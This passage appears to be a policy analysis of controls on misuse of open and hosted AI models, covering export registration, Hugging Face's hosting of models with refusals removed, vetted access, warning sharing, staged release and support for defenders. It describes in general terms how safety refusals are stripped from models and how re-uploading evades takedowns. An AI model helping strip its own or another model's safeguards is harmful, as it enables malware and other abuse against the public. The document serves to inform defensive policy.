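The consultation closed on 15 November. Two days later, *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, still described the catalogue as a draft. But since 16 October, a temporary rule has required exporters to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration for open release and overseas licensing within a week, according to an account linked to state television, cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk reads as a possible reference to open-sourcing.

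Some companies acted before the rules were final. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights. The timing suggests the draft rules had some influence. But Tencent's chief AI scientist had spoken publicly about the harm such models could do, and Alibaba may have had commercial reasons to keep its best model private.

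If the developers really removed the abilities, these changes would do more than refusal training, because editing out a model's refusals doesn't give it skills it lacks. But the article gives no test results, so it is unclear how much offensive ability remains or how easily further training could restore what was removed. The changes also make the model less useful to defenders, because finding flaws and attacking them require related skills. The changes don't affect the copies of GLM-5.3 and older models that people already have.

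### Hosting sites

Hugging Face prohibits models intended to damage computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In November 2026, Transformer examined how well the site enforced this policy. The Taiwanese news report *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) describes its findings. In early October, Hugging Face had taken down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker advertised for offensive cyber operations. Other models from the same maker, with labels such as "unrestricted", were still available, including a version of GLM-5.3 that supposedly refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another user had published a version and claimed that it had produced ransomware and programs that record a victim's typing.

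The makers may exaggerate in their descriptions, but the descriptions show a weakness in a hosting policy based on a model's purpose. A model without refusals can write malicious code whether or not its page mentions hacking. If the host removes only models with incriminating descriptions, the makers can upload the same weights again with a different description.

The host could instead ban every model whose maker has deliberately removed its refusals. In July the site had more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", so the labelled ones would be easy to find. But the ban would also affect security testers and researchers. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert, told Transformer that such models were useful for investigating vulnerabilities, though he saw clear risks in giving them away and wanted Hugging Face to discuss its policy. Catherine Flick, a professor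 of ethics and games technology, thought the benefits did not justify the risks. Andrew Arditi, an AI researcher, wanted a compromise that would let people customise models without removing nearly all their safeguards.

A site could also restrict the files to people who give their names and explain their work. Hugging Face already lets publishers do this, and could require it for the most dangerous models. Legitimate users would lose some privacy and convenience, and one dishonest applicant could still share the files elsewhere.

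The benefit of removing an edited model depends on how hard it is to make another. Anyone can repeat the edit on a small model in minutes with a free tool, so taking down the finished version achieves little. Editing a model as large as GLM-5.3 costs thousands of dollars, which people avoid spending if they can download an edited copy for free. Hosts should therefore probably remove edited copies of very large models first.

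A host can check the hash of each new upload against a list of hashes of banned files. This catches only exact copies, because changing a single weight produces a different hash. To catch altered copies, the host would also need to compare the weights themselves or test how the model behaves. None of these measures affects copies on private computers or other sites.

Cloud companies could also help limit misuse, because few people own the hardware to run a model as large as GLM-5.3. A cloud company could check the identity of customers who rent many advanced chips and act on reports of abuse. Inspecting everything customers run would be far more intrusive and would undermine the privacy that leads many businesses to choose open models. An attacker could also avoid these controls by renting from a less careful company.

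### Identity checks and vetted access

A hosted service can ask for more information about its users. Identity checks help it link accounts when someone splits a harmful task across them, but they somewhat reduce every user's privacy.

Identity checks verify the account holder, who may not be the person asking the question. Checking documents when an account opened would not have revealed the dozens of scientists who used Claude through a single platform, so an operator also has to look for resellers and shared accounts.

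The directive of 12 June depended on customers' nationality, which Anthropic did not know, so the company had to treat every customer as a possible foreigner and all of them lost access. Nationality is also a poor guide to intention, because most foreign users are harmless and an American can be a criminal. A rule restricting a dangerous ability would burden fewer people than one restricting whole models, if the operator could separate that ability from the rest.

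Vetted access gives most users a restricted model and approved users a more capable one. Project Glasswing is one version, and OpenAI and Z.ai have similar arrangements for sensitive cyber functions. Checking a security tester's employer gives a service evidence that the text of a request can't provide. Experiments by Sun and colleagues suggest that recognising ordinary users in this way could greatly reduce false blocks.

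The main drawback of requiring the company's approval is that some legitimate users may not get it. An independent researcher or a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software will find it harder to prove what they do than a large bank's security team will. The company also decides who may use a tool that could affect its competitors or critics. Published criteria, a deadline for decisions and an appeal to someone outside the company would reduce these problems. Universities and national cybersecurity agencies could vouch for people without a well-known employer.

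Vetting doesn't stop a dishonest employee or someone who steals an approved account, so approved users still need monitoring. Vetting also becomes less useful as open models improve. Once attackers can download a model with the same abilities, the checks do little to slow them but still burden honest customers. Operators should review each restriction when a comparable open model appears.

### Sharing warnings between companies

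Companies can share details of suspicious accounts, payments and network addresses to help each other catch attackers who use several services. Anthropic shared technical traces with other developers after the 2025 espionage campaign.

Companies can share most information about attackers without including what users wrote. For example, a company can share the address of a server that attackers control, or a hash of a payment detail that other companies can compare with their own records. If an attacker splits a task among several companies' models, each part looks harmless, so no company has a reason to report it. To find such a task, the companies would have to pool data about ordinary requests, which would expose information about many innocent people to catch a few attackers.

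Automatically copying another company's bans would also spread its mistakes. If other companies had copied the bans that Anthropic later reversed on appeal, those users would have wrongly lost access to several services. Under a safer arrangement, companies would treat a warning as a reason to investigate, record the evidence behind it, and withdraw it everywhere after a successful appeal.

American companies also worry that cooperating with competitors could breach antitrust law, and the leading laboratories have asked Congress for legal protection. The Manhattan Institute proposes that companies accepting this protection be required to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. This would help businesses that want American models, but it would tie a measure against misuse to the release of more models whose use no company can monitor.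 The evaluators would have to test each model with its refusals removed and be free to stop a release, even if that disrupted the schedule.

Companies also monitor for distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers. Moonshot has denied that its model's performance came from distillation. One of The Business Times' sources said better defences against distillation had helped delay GLM-5.5. If the source is right, hosted services can slow the progress of some open models, though they can't undo what those models have already learned.

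### Staged release

A developer can also release a model in stages, first to its own testers, then to selected defenders, then to the public as a hosted service, and finally as weights. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, publishing larger and larger versions over nine months. During the hosted stage, the developer can see how people try to misuse the model and still correct mistakes. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service before its weights were available.

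The delay can give defenders time to repair the flaws that the model finds, and give the developer a chance to cancel the last stage. Cancelling depends on deciding in advance which results would prevent publication. If the developer has already promised the weights by a certain date, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, customers and competitors will make it hard to stop. Alibaba has kept its latest flagship hosted, which shows that a company can stop before the last stage.

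Staged release hurts businesses and researchers who need their own copy of a model, because they have to wait for one or never get one. It also does nothing about a dangerous model that is already public.

### Help for defenders

Stronger defences work whatever model an attacker uses, including one downloaded years ago, so they are the best answer to copies that nobody can recall. Much of the work is ordinary maintenance. A hospital that installs updates monthly instead of quarterly can get a fix up to two months sooner, which is useful when open models are only months behind closed ones.

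Funding could pay for staff to install updates, for tests of old equipment and for upkeep of the free software that large companies depend on. Volunteers maintain much of this software, and hundreds of AI-generated reports of possible flaws may be more than they can handle. Funding should therefore cover checking and repairing flaws as well as finding them.

In July 2026 Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose partners include Microsoft, IBM, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face. The alliance plans to share open tools and research for testing and protecting AI systems. This could help organisations that Project Glasswing leaves out, but a hospital without staff to run the tools would benefit little, even if they are free.

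To guard against biological weapons, companies that make DNA to order can check their customers and the sequences they request. These checks apply even if a person got the design from a private model, but they miss anyone who can make the DNA without ordering it. For sexual images, victims need services that remove pictures quickly and police who can identify the people sharing them, because a software update can't protect someone whose photograph is already online.
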